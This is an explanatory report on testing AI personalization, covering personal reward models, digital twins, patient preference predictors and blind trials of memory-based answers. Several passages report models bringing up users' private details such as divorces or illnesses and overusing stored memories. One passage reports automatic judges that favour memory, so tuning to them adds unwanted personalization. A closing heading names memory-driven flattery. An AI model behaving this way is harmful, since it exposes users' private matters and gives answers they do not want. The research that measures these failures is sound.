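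*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model could gain from knowing exactly what a user wants. It used 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. Without any information about the user, the best model identified the answer that covered the points 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. With the user's list, accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%.

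The gap of more than 20 points is an upper limit on what knowledge of the user could add on these questions. Gemini both wrote the answers from the list and used the list to tell them apart, so its near-perfect score is unsurprising. The users never chose between the answers. Human raters found the answers that avoided the list somewhat less helpful in general, which partly explains how models did so well without information about the user.

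Inferring the list from a user's history proved harder. Adding the user's earlier posts to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no history.

### Real users and a strong shared model

Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on real choices. Their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, is unrelated to the similarly named one just described. It draws on 723 PRISM users and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, and only requests on which tastes seemed likely to differ. They also dropped pairs of answers on which five language models agreed, so the test was bound to be difficult for a judge with no information about the user.

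The next table gives accuracy for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In the first four rows, it acts as a judge that reads both responses and picks one. For the last two rows, the researchers trained it further on users' comparisons to produce a single score.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with a written description of her | 53.7% | 53.8% |
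| Judge with a selection of her past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with both | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Shared reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Shared reward model with descriptions | 72.2% | 64.0% |

Personal prompts improved the judge by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena, and all of the gain came from the past choices. With a description alone, the judge did slightly worse than with no personal prompt. Ryan and colleagues also had another model check whether the descriptions matched what PRISM users had said they wanted from an AI. It found a strong match for 56% of users, but also for 46% to 47% when it compared the descriptions with what randomly chosen users had said. Much of the descriptions' content would therefore have suited many other people.

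Learning what these users generally like improved the shared reward model far more than learning about each user improved the judge, so a developer who tested only the judge would have overestimated the importance of a personal model. Adding user descriptions to the shared model raised its Chatbot Arena score by 0.7 points, but each score has a margin of error of about five points. The test therefore can't show whether personal information still helps once the shared model is good.

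The test is somewhat unfair to personal methods because the shared model could learn from everyone's comparisons, including those of people with too little history for a personal model. Ryan and colleagues tested three earlier personal methods that used only the filtered data, and all three scored below the shared model.

P-GenRM, a later method from a team at Alibaba, does better than the shared model. For each request, it reads some of the user's past choices, infers what they probably want in that situation, writes weighted criteria and scores the responses against them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on PersonalRewardBench.

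| Data and model size | Shared reward model | P-GenRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 8 billion parameters | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| PRISM, 8 billion | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, 70 billion | 71.1% | 73.4% |
| PRISM, 70 billion | 63.4% | 66.2% |

The standard errors are about two points on Chatbot Arena and less than one on PRISM, so the smaller PRISM gains are among the better supported. Averaging 16 scorings based on the user's own history and eight based on similar users' histories raised the smaller model's accuracy to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM.

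The two columns differ in more than personal information. P-GenRM reasons in writing before it scores, and its training included reasoning examples from a stronger model, while the shared model only produces a number, so some of the gain could come from the reasoning. Another result suggests that the user's own history matters too. When P-GenRM scored responses using only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, no better than the shared model on the first and clearly worse on the second. But someone else's history can mislead a model that has learned to rely on history, so the drop overstates how much the right history helps. Training the same reasoning model without any history would give a cleaner comparison.

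P-GenRM's accuracy doesn't seem to depend on whether a user's tastes are common. The researchers sorted PRISM users' inferred preferences into 50 groups of 18 to 930 comparisons each. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across groups, and the average over groups was almost the same as the average over comparisons. But the groups are based on descriptions inferred by a model, so if the model missed a user's unusual preference, that user could end up in an ordinary group.

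### A null result on PRISM and Community Alignment

Eldagla and colleagues isolated the personal part more directly by setting every user's deviation from the shared direction to zero and measuring how accuracy changed. They ran each response through an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted the shared and personal directions to the 4,096 numbers that the model uses to represent the response.

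The study used data from 1,029 people in PRISM and 200 in Community Alignment, the dataset built from deliberately varied answers. On Community Alignment, the existing reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and the study's method predicted 67.0%. The whole improvement came from the shared direction. The personal terms lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs. Replacing a user's fitted direction with another user's made almost no difference to accuracy on either dataset.

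The researchers checked whether their method had hidden a gain. They tried nine strengths of the penalty that keeps the deviations small, including no penalty, and found no benefit at any setting. Users with at least 200 or 250 comparisons showed no benefit either. They also tried adapting the model to 60 people it had never seen. The shared direction predicted 66.6% of these people's choices. Adding a personal term, which mostly fit noise when there were few comparisons, lowered this to 65.4% after five comparisons, 65.5% after ten, 66.3% after 25 and 66.1% after 50.

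A null result could mean that the method can't detect individual preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data with planted preferences. In one test, they invented 60 users who disagreed so much that a single shared direction predicted only 52% of choices, while a direction fitted to each user predicted 91%. In another, they took the real PRISM response pairs, removed people's existing preference along one direction, and made one group of users favour that direction and another oppose it. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

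The null result is good evidence against large, widespread gains from this kind of personal model on these data. It is weaker evidence against gains for atypical users. If one user in a hundred gained 20 points and nobody else gained anything, average accuracy would rise by 0.2 points. That is about as large as the variation between runs, so the researchers' averages can't rule out such a gain.

### How a formatting error produced 98% accuracy

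Eldagla and colleagues had planned to compare their method with LoRe, the earlier method that gives each user non-negative weights on shared rewards. When they ran LoRe's published code, it predicted about 98% of held-out choices. They traced this score to a step in data preparation that stored the preferred response as text but the rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response by its punctuation, without learning anything about preferences.

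With both responses in the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. LoRe's developers confirmed that the error had affected their published figures. In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe fitted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but predicted only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorized the training choices.

The held-out pairs had the same brackets, so testing on them didn't expose the error. Testing a shared model would have exposed it, because that model would also have scored about 98%. Even without that comparison, the figure was implausible, given how often people contradict their earlier choices.

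### Why the personal terms might add nothing

The null result has several possible explanations, and they call for different responses from a developer.

PRISM may contain too few comparisons per person. That explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, where the typical user in the study had 225 pairs, probably from about 75 separate choices, since picking a favourite from four answers gives three pairs. That should be enough to reveal a strong preference that comes up often, but may not be enough for a weak one or one that matters in only a few requests. The planted preferences don't settle this, because even the weakest one in the PRISM test was half as large as the typical difference between two responses.

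The candidate answers may have been too alike for personal taste to matter. This is plausible for PRISM, where answers were short and later turns came from a single model, but less so for Community Alignment, where answers were more varied. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found useful variety even among answers from one model. It trained a small program to choose the sampled answer that seemed closest to what a particular user would write. The program's choices kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while those of general reward models soon stopped improving. The choices were scored by word overlap with the user's real text, so the program may partly have learned what human writing looks like in general.

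Another possibility is that the 4,096 numbers left out what people disagree about. The underlying reward model was trained to score general quality and may miss details such as whether a letter contains an apology. The planted preferences can't rule this out either, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them using those same numbers and so planted only preferences that the representation could express. P-GenRM's gains on PRISM fit this explanation, because it takes past choices as text. But its test included only requests where tastes seemed likely to differ, while Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM without that filter, so both results could be right even if the representation is adequate.

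Finally, people may have few lasting differences in how they judge short chatbot answers. *PEARL* reports that in PRISM, users' average ratings of the same model had a standard deviation of more than 13 points, even for the model on which they agreed most. This variation doesn't prove that people have lasting differences in judgment, because some people give higher scores to everything and everyone asked different questions.

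A developer could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Collect several hundred choices from each person | The gain grows with the number of choices |
| Answers too alike | Show the same people both similar and deliberately varied answers | A gain appears only with the varied answers |
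| Wrong representation | Keep the people and test choices fixed, but represent the answers differently | A gain appears with some representations |
| Request already reveals taste | Give everyone the same requests | The gain is larger than with people's own requests |
| Little individuality | Ask people the same questions again | Persistent disagreement is close to zero |

The best first test is to repeat questions, because substantial disagreement that persists would show that the personal model is missing something it could learn. A lack of data looks like the weakest explanation for the Community Alignment result, but the evidence doesn't show whether the cause is a poor representation or a real lack of individuality. Either way, the result covers only chatbot answers, so the developer of the teacher's assistant would have to test her choice between a flight and a night train separately.

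### Controls for a sound test

The shared model should use the same comparisons, the same underlying language model and the same amount of tuning as the personal one. Setting the personal terms to zero, as Eldagla and colleagues did, keeps everything else equal. A separately trained shared model is also a useful comparison, because the shared part of a larger model may not be the best shared model available.

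The developer should also score each person's choices with a model fitted to someone else. If the method puts past choices in a prompt, the developer can insert another user's choices instead. Even those may help a judge, because they show what people on that website tend to prefer. The following invented scores show why both comparisons are necessary.

| Own model | Shared model | Another user's model | Likely meaning |
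|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 66% | 66% | The personal part does nothing |
| 66% | 66% | 58% | Models differ between users but predict no better than the shared one |
| 72% | 66% | 72% | The gain comes from something other than knowledge of the individual |
| 72% | 66% | 60% | The model has learned something useful about the individual |

A developer can check whether the test would detect a real preference by planting one in simulated users. The planted preference should vary from strong to barely noticeable, to show how small a preference the method can find. It should also depend on a feature of the text. For example, the developer could add apologies to some letters, make simulated users reject those letters more often, and check whether the fitted models predict the higher rejection rate. This can reveal that a model's internal representation ignores apologies, which would stay hidden if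 the preference were defined by the model's internal numbers.

Comparisons from the same request should all go into the training data or all go into the test data. Otherwise, if a user ranks three drafts of a letter in the order A, B, C, and the training data include A over B and B over C, a model can predict A over C by memorizing which drafts won, without having learned why she prefers A. The test should use new requests, ideally later ones, because an assistant has to predict future choices from past ones.

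To catch errors like the one in LoRe's code, a developer can try to predict the winner from superficial features alone. Ma and colleagues did this for Personalized RewardBench. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of" identified the intended answer up to 65% of the time. Guessing would score 50% and the best reward model scores 76%, so the classifier's margin over chance is large enough to matter.

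The final test needs real users judging answers to their own requests. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu et al., 2025) used invented people and had nine annotators decide which answer suited each of them. Models did much better with an explicit profile, but no better with retrieved memories than with no information about the person. The annotators could judge only whether an answer fitted the description. Strangers given a profile of a retired teacher might well agree that she would like a gentle letter, but their agreement wouldn't show that a real person with that profile would like it.

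Language models that play real people have a similar weakness. In the PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play 530 returning PRISM participants. It broadly reproduced their overall ranking of four chatbots, but it agreed with their individual judgments far less than they agreed with themselves. This weakness can matter when a method is tested on invented users. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests with such users, answers from variational preference learning, the neural-network method described earlier, beat the ordinary ones 80% of the time after ten comparisons. On the real choices in PersonalRewardBench, the method predicted 55% to 58% correctly, while shared models of the same sizes predicted 62% to 69%. The two tests used different measures, but only the one on real people showed that a shared model would have worked better for them.

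## Testing predictions of a person's decisions

An assistant can draft two letters and let the user pick one. But when it buys a ticket or sends money for the user, it has to predict what they would decide, and they may learn of a mistake only afterwards. Researchers have tested how well language models predict a particular person's answers to questions, and how well relatives predict what a patient would choose.

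### What a two-hour interview adds

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI program interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and played games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model information about one participant at a time and told it to answer as that person would. The figures below come from their revised analysis, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

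| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Predictions from the interview and survey answers together were 13.5 points more accurate than that baseline, which is two thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's consistency in repeating their own answers. Some of the gain came from looking up answers, since the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten, even after the researchers had removed questions that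 duplicated the interview. Predictions from a random fifth of each transcript were still 67.1% accurate, so a developer may not need two hours of a user's time.

The study is better known for the higher score of about 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports for interview-based simulations in the original version, compared with 70% for simulations based on demographics. The paper explains that both scores are percentages of how consistently people gave the same answers themselves. On that scale, the interview-based simulations in the revised analysis score 87%, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%.

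Personal data did not help the model predict choices in the games, such as how to divide money with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.27 with demographics and by 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The model's choices were closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most money. An assistant might therefore have data showing that the retired teacher values generosity and still underestimate how much the teacher would give.

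### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that answers as one particular person, using detailed information about that person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public dataset for making twins by asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions, which took each person an average of 2.42 hours. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the twins' accuracy as about 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. The first test of these twins didn't compare them with twins based only on demographics.

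Peng, Gui and colleagues made the comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a fraction of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the error is one-sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

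| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model, no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model with all the survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full survey raised accuracy by 0.014 over no personal data and by only 0.002 over demographics, which could be due to chance. It improved the correlation more, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. Peng and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly.

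An assistant can correctly rank people by the strength of a preference and still make the wrong decision for one of them. Suppose the teacher accepts fourteen extra hours of travel to avoid a flight and her neighbour accepts two. A demographic model predicts five hours for each of them, while a personal model predicts seven for the teacher and three for the neighbour. The personal model ranks the two correctly, but the night train takes eleven hours longer than the flight, so with either model the assistant wrongly books the teacher a flight. Neither average accuracy nor correlation shows how many decisions are right, so a developer has to score the decisions directly.

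The twins also stayed too close to the typical answer, an extreme case of the shrinkage described earlier. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by 0.175 from those of a model with no personal data and by 0.252 from those of the people they imitated. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

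Park and colleagues' revised analysis shows that twins need not stay so close to the typical answer. Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no personal data 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the no-data simulation 75% of the time. The two studies used different models and scoring, but their different questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, which the interviews had covered, while Peng and colleagues put people in new situations.

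Other research also suggests that the value of personal data depends on the task. *Synthetic Personalities* describes Psych-201, a set of behavioural tests on which giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) deliberately includes a test that favours personalization, because the outcomes are directly related to party identity. Detailed personal data can predict clearly better than demographics when they are relevant to the question, but a long profile may add almost nothing to predictions of a new kind of decision. For example, a record of the teacher's journeys is unlikely to show how she would divide her savings between two nieces.

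### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

When patients can't make their own medical decisions, doctors often ask a relative to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. To test how well this works, researchers ask patients whether they would want a treatment in an imagined situation, such as a coma, and ask their relatives to predict the answers. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report the results of their systematic review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 predictions. Relatives and other stand-ins were right about 68% of the time. Stand-ins the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint.

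In the review, discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review that found a median agreement of 71%, includes a 1994 study that linked earlier discussions to better predictions. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such discussions may mainly make relatives less likely to say they don't know. If so, relatives become more confident without becoming more accurate, and the same could happen to an assistant that adds pages of notes about its user.

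Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that used no personal information. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios where they could compare the rule with relatives' predictions, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why the relatives did better than their usual 68%.

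### Predicting treatment wishes from data

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed rule, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient who can no longer decide would have wanted.

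In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict if a person would want resuscitation, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. They built one model from demographics, another from data that medical records usually contain, and a third that added richer information about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. Since even the demographic model beat the partners, this advantage alone doesn't show that the richer personal information was useful.

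The main objection to population data is that they are the wrong kind of evidence. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes their use as a threat to autonomy, because a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values instead of what people of the same age or race tend to choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose answering this objection by fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. They imagine a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. Most women like her might refuse tube feeding, but her own writing could show that she would want it.

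Some critics reply that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons, even if it has read everything she wrote. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a husband reports what his wife told him last week, doctors take it seriously even if he never understood why she felt that way. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, add that a language model can cite evidence for people to check, such as an old email in which a patient said he would never want to be kept alive after a stroke like the one a friend's father had. This is a good answer, but only if someone checks the evidence, because a language model can also give a convincing reason for a wrong prediction.

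Another objection is that people care how others reach decisions about them. Someone might accept a prediction based on her medical records but not one based on her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would make the system voluntary and let people choose its sources. They report that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants. Relatives may value their own involvement more. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for patients supported using predictors, but they wanted to control how doctors used them.

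Critics also warn that a personalized model could fall back on the typical view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that only testing can settle, and they have not yet tested a full prototype. In an earlier paper, they claimed that with enough personal data, a model's predictions would no longer depend on the patient resembling other people. Peng and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume this, because their twins stayed close to the typical answer even when given a person's replies to more than 500 questions.

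Old writings can also mislead because people discover some of their preferences only when they face the details. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people worked through five scenarios to train an experimental agent to make medical decisions for them. Nine changed at least one preference they had given it. After a scenario made resuscitation seem burdensome, one person sharply lowered the settings for how much pain and cost to accept.

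### When the common answer beats personal insight

People often make predictions about others by assuming that others share their views, which is called projection. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested when this helps by asking people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school or their own spouse. Projection was excessive for 63% of those predicting consumers, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses. Across all groups, 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own views. Those views were a rough guide, but participants had trouble finding better information and using it consistently.

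An assistant's population prior is a similarly rough guide. It can predict a person's decisions better than a detailed personal profile if the assistant misreads the profile or applies it inconsistently.

In *Older but not wiser*, Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010) asked 58 couples to predict, on a four-point scale, how much their partners would like 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs, and compared these predictions with the most common rating in each age group. Younger couples, who had been together for about two years, predicted 42.2% of the ratings exactly, while the most common rating would have been right 40.6% of the time. Older couples, who had been together for about 41 years, predicted 36.5% exactly, against 44.1% for the most common rating. Both groups thought they had got about 62% right.

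The older partners may have projected their own preferences too much. When their own rating differed from their partner's, they predicted their own rating 48% of the time, compared with 37% for younger partners. But the younger couples' advantage came mainly from predicting strong likes and dislikes, and the study couldn't rule out other causes, such as cognitive decline with age or a difference between generations. The researchers had chosen unfamiliar items, so partners couldn't draw on specific memories. *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2019), which used a much larger German sample, found that people in longer relationships were better at predicting their partners' preferences for common foods. But there, too, people predicted their partners' typical preferences more accurately than their unusual ones.

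Personal insight can only make a difference when it leads someone to depart from the common answer. With two options,

change in accuracy = share of cases with a departure × (2q − 1)

where q is the share of departures that turn out to be right. Departing therefore helps only if it is right more than half the time. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study of imagined strokes in which 200 pairs of patients and stand-ins faced a series of such choices. The next table applies the formula to three of them.

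| Choice | Stand-ins right | Common answer right | Departures from the common answer | Departures that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 11 | 2 |
| A clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 27 | 9 |

The stand-ins would have scored higher than 96% by always giving the common answer. They departed from it 43 times and were right in 12 of those cases. The common answer has a slight advantage here because it comes from the same patients' choices, but the stand-ins would have needed far better judgment to beat it.

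Rare preferences are especially difficult to predict. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people want something unusual, and a personal model correctly flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 40 people who want the unusual option and 95 who don't, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. Assuming that everyone wants the usual option would be right for 95% of people, while acting on every flag would be right for 89.5%. The model is still useful if the assistant treats a flag as a reason to ask, because asking the 135 flagged people would identify 40 of the 50 who want the unusual option.

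### What to require before an assistant decides unasked

Unlike an unconscious patient, the teacher can usually answer a question. Her assistant should decide without asking only if the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of interrupting her. If a question costs her 0.2 and always produces the right answer, the assistant needs to be at least this sure:

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Confidence needed |
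|---|---|---|
| Tone of a letter | 1 | 80% |
| Booking a journey | 10 | 98% |
| Sending a large gift | 50 | 99.6% |

These limits apply to typical choices as well as unusual ones, so the 95% chance of preferring a flight in the earlier example isn't high enough to book one without asking. For some decisions, no personal model will be accurate enough. Park and colleagues' participants repeated their own survey answers only 79.5% of the time. If the teacher were equally inconsistent about journeys, nobody could predict her choices with 98% accuracy. She is probably more consistent about something that matters so much to her, but the developer has to measure that.

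The developer should test the assistant on real decisions of the kind it will make, because success in predicting survey answers did not extend to games with money. The test should compare the assistant's accuracy with that of guessing the most common choice, that of predicting from demographics, and how consistently the person makes the same choice when asked again. It should separately count how often the assistant is right when it departs from the common choice, and how often it follows that choice when the person wanted something else. It should also check whether the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 98% confidence are right about 98% of the time.

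An assistant can predict a decision accurately and still lack permission to act on it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) distinguishes the factual question of what a patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others should follow that choice. The teacher can set her assistant's permissions in advance by saying which decisions it may make alone and which records it may use. She might let it book any night train under €200 but require it to ask before sending a gift, even when it predicts with high confidence that she would agree.

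## Testing whether people prefer personalized answers

An assistant can predict what a user wants and still write answers she likes less when it uses that knowledge. A developer can check for this with a blind trial. The same model answers one of the user's real questions twice, once with its stored memory of her and once without. She then picks the answer she would rather have received, without knowing which is which.

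### The same question with and without memory

The trial in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* follows this design closely. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to get a list of facts about themselves and questions they had recently asked. They then added things they had done in the past month to the list. For each question, the software retrieved nine of these memories, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with them and one without.

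The researchers tried three sets of instructions for using the memories. Under the conservative set, the model could use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. Under the ordinary set, the model was supposed to work in relevant memories naturally, and under the aggressive set, it was supposed to look for connections to the user's life in every question. Participants could rate either answer slightly or much better, or rate the two about the same. After the researchers removed unreliable responses, 821 judgments from 87 people remained.

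| Condition | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary instructions | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary instructions | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary instructions | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

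Under ordinary instructions, the gap between the two answers is small enough that it could be due to chance. If each set of instructions got about a third of the judgments, the margin of error on the gap is about 11 percentage points. The gap under aggressive instructions is almost 15 points, so pushing a model to personalize more probably makes its answers worse.

People clearly preferred Gemini's answers without memory, but leaned towards answers with memory from the other two models. Claude's figures are the least certain because it wrote only 45 of the 291 pairs on which people had a strong preference. No weighted average of the three models' figures exactly matches the overall figures, so the rows may cover slightly different sets of judgments. Even so, a result for one model may not hold for another.

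Fewer than one judgment in five was a tie, so the near-even split doesn't mean that memory made no difference. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the model asked what "them" meant. With a note about the Tom Holland Spider-Man films, it suggested one film per evening, and the participant slightly preferred that answer. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The model with memory scheduled the work for noon, when the participant was usually most productive, but the participant much preferred the other answer. That answer also set aside time for checks the next morning, so memory may not explain the preference.

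These percentages don't describe everyday use. For each participant, a language model compared the two answers to every question, and the researchers kept the 15 pairs that differed most because of memory. On a random sample of questions, memory might leave most answers almost unchanged. The selection may also have favoured answers that overused memory.

Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called an answer much better and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so people reversed their choice in at most 32% of cases.

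### Automatic judges favour memory

The researchers also tested whether automatic judges could stand in for users. On the 291 pairs with a strong preference, users chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time when it saw the question, the memories and both answers, and the reward model Skywork chose it 81.1% of the time. Neither predicted users' choices well. GPT-5.2 matched them in 58.1% of pairs and Skywork in 52.9%, while always picking the answer without memory would have matched 55.0%.

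When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input, it chose the answer with memory only 19.6% of the time, so its preference for that answer depended on the memories. A developer who tunes an assistant to score well with such a judge will probably get more personalization than users want.

A model trained on the users' own judgments did better, matching 72.8% of the choices of people who weren't in its training data. People tended to prefer the personalized answer when it had more headings and when it was longer. These were the model's two strongest predictors, and neither concerns memory. People also preferred the personalized answer when the memories were relevant and the assumptions about the user were justified.

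A test of whether people prefer answers that use memory can therefore end up measuring their preferences for length and formatting. The human study in *FSPO* (2025), which presents a method for personalizing from a few examples, partly controlled for this. It had the comparison model write answers of similar length, about 250 words, and compared only answers that presented the same number of views.

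### How over-personalization shows itself

Over-personalization means using knowledge of the user where it doesn't improve the answer. The simplest form is mentioning something irrelevant, such as the retired teacher's night trains when she asks how a language model works. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,700 questions about 20 users. Adding memory lowered a model's score by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it.

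A model without memory has no personal details to bring in, so it can hardly fail that part of the test. The scores measure the harm memory does but not its benefits. Memory systems returned notes even when nothing in storage was relevant, and the models then gave those notes more than twice as much weight, relative to length, as the question, which helps explain the harm.

A note can be on the right subject and still not apply, so filtering out notes on other subjects isn't enough. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) has 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. A classifier given only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in both situations for 99.4% of pairs. When eight recent models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations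 in 71% to 92% of pairs and got both answers right in only 3.6% to 18.3%.

In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn from a list of possible replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later. Lu and colleagues score the written answer as a failure. But someone who says they drink "only" hand-poured coffee might rather have no coffee than coffee from an urn. The scores measure whether models follow a sensible reading of the situation, but no real user confirmed that reading. They also leave out answers that covered both possibilities, which some users would find helpful.

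Memory can also narrow an answer too much, when an assistant lets a user's preference dominate although general suggestions would also be useful. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to treat a preference: ignore it, let it support a general answer, or let it dominate. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people recognized this 86% of the time, while four models did so 6% to 38% of the time. GPT-5 scored 12%, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 28%.

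Repetition is harder to notice because each answer may look fine by itself. An assistant that knows the teacher likes trains might suggest a railway museum for Saturday, a railway novel for the journey and a model engine for her nephew. Hu and colleagues measured repetition by asking several questions about one interest and calculating how similar the answers were. In their main results, memory made every model's answers more alike.

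Users may not want an assistant to mention a personal detail, even when it is true and relevant. *PersonaMem-v3* includes questions that a model should answer without bringing up a private event such as a divorce or an illness. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers when it read the user's full history and in 6.5% when it read a written summary instead. Across three tests of restraint, the summary raised Gemini's score from 57.0% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 75.4% to 71.0%.

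### When memory encourages flattery

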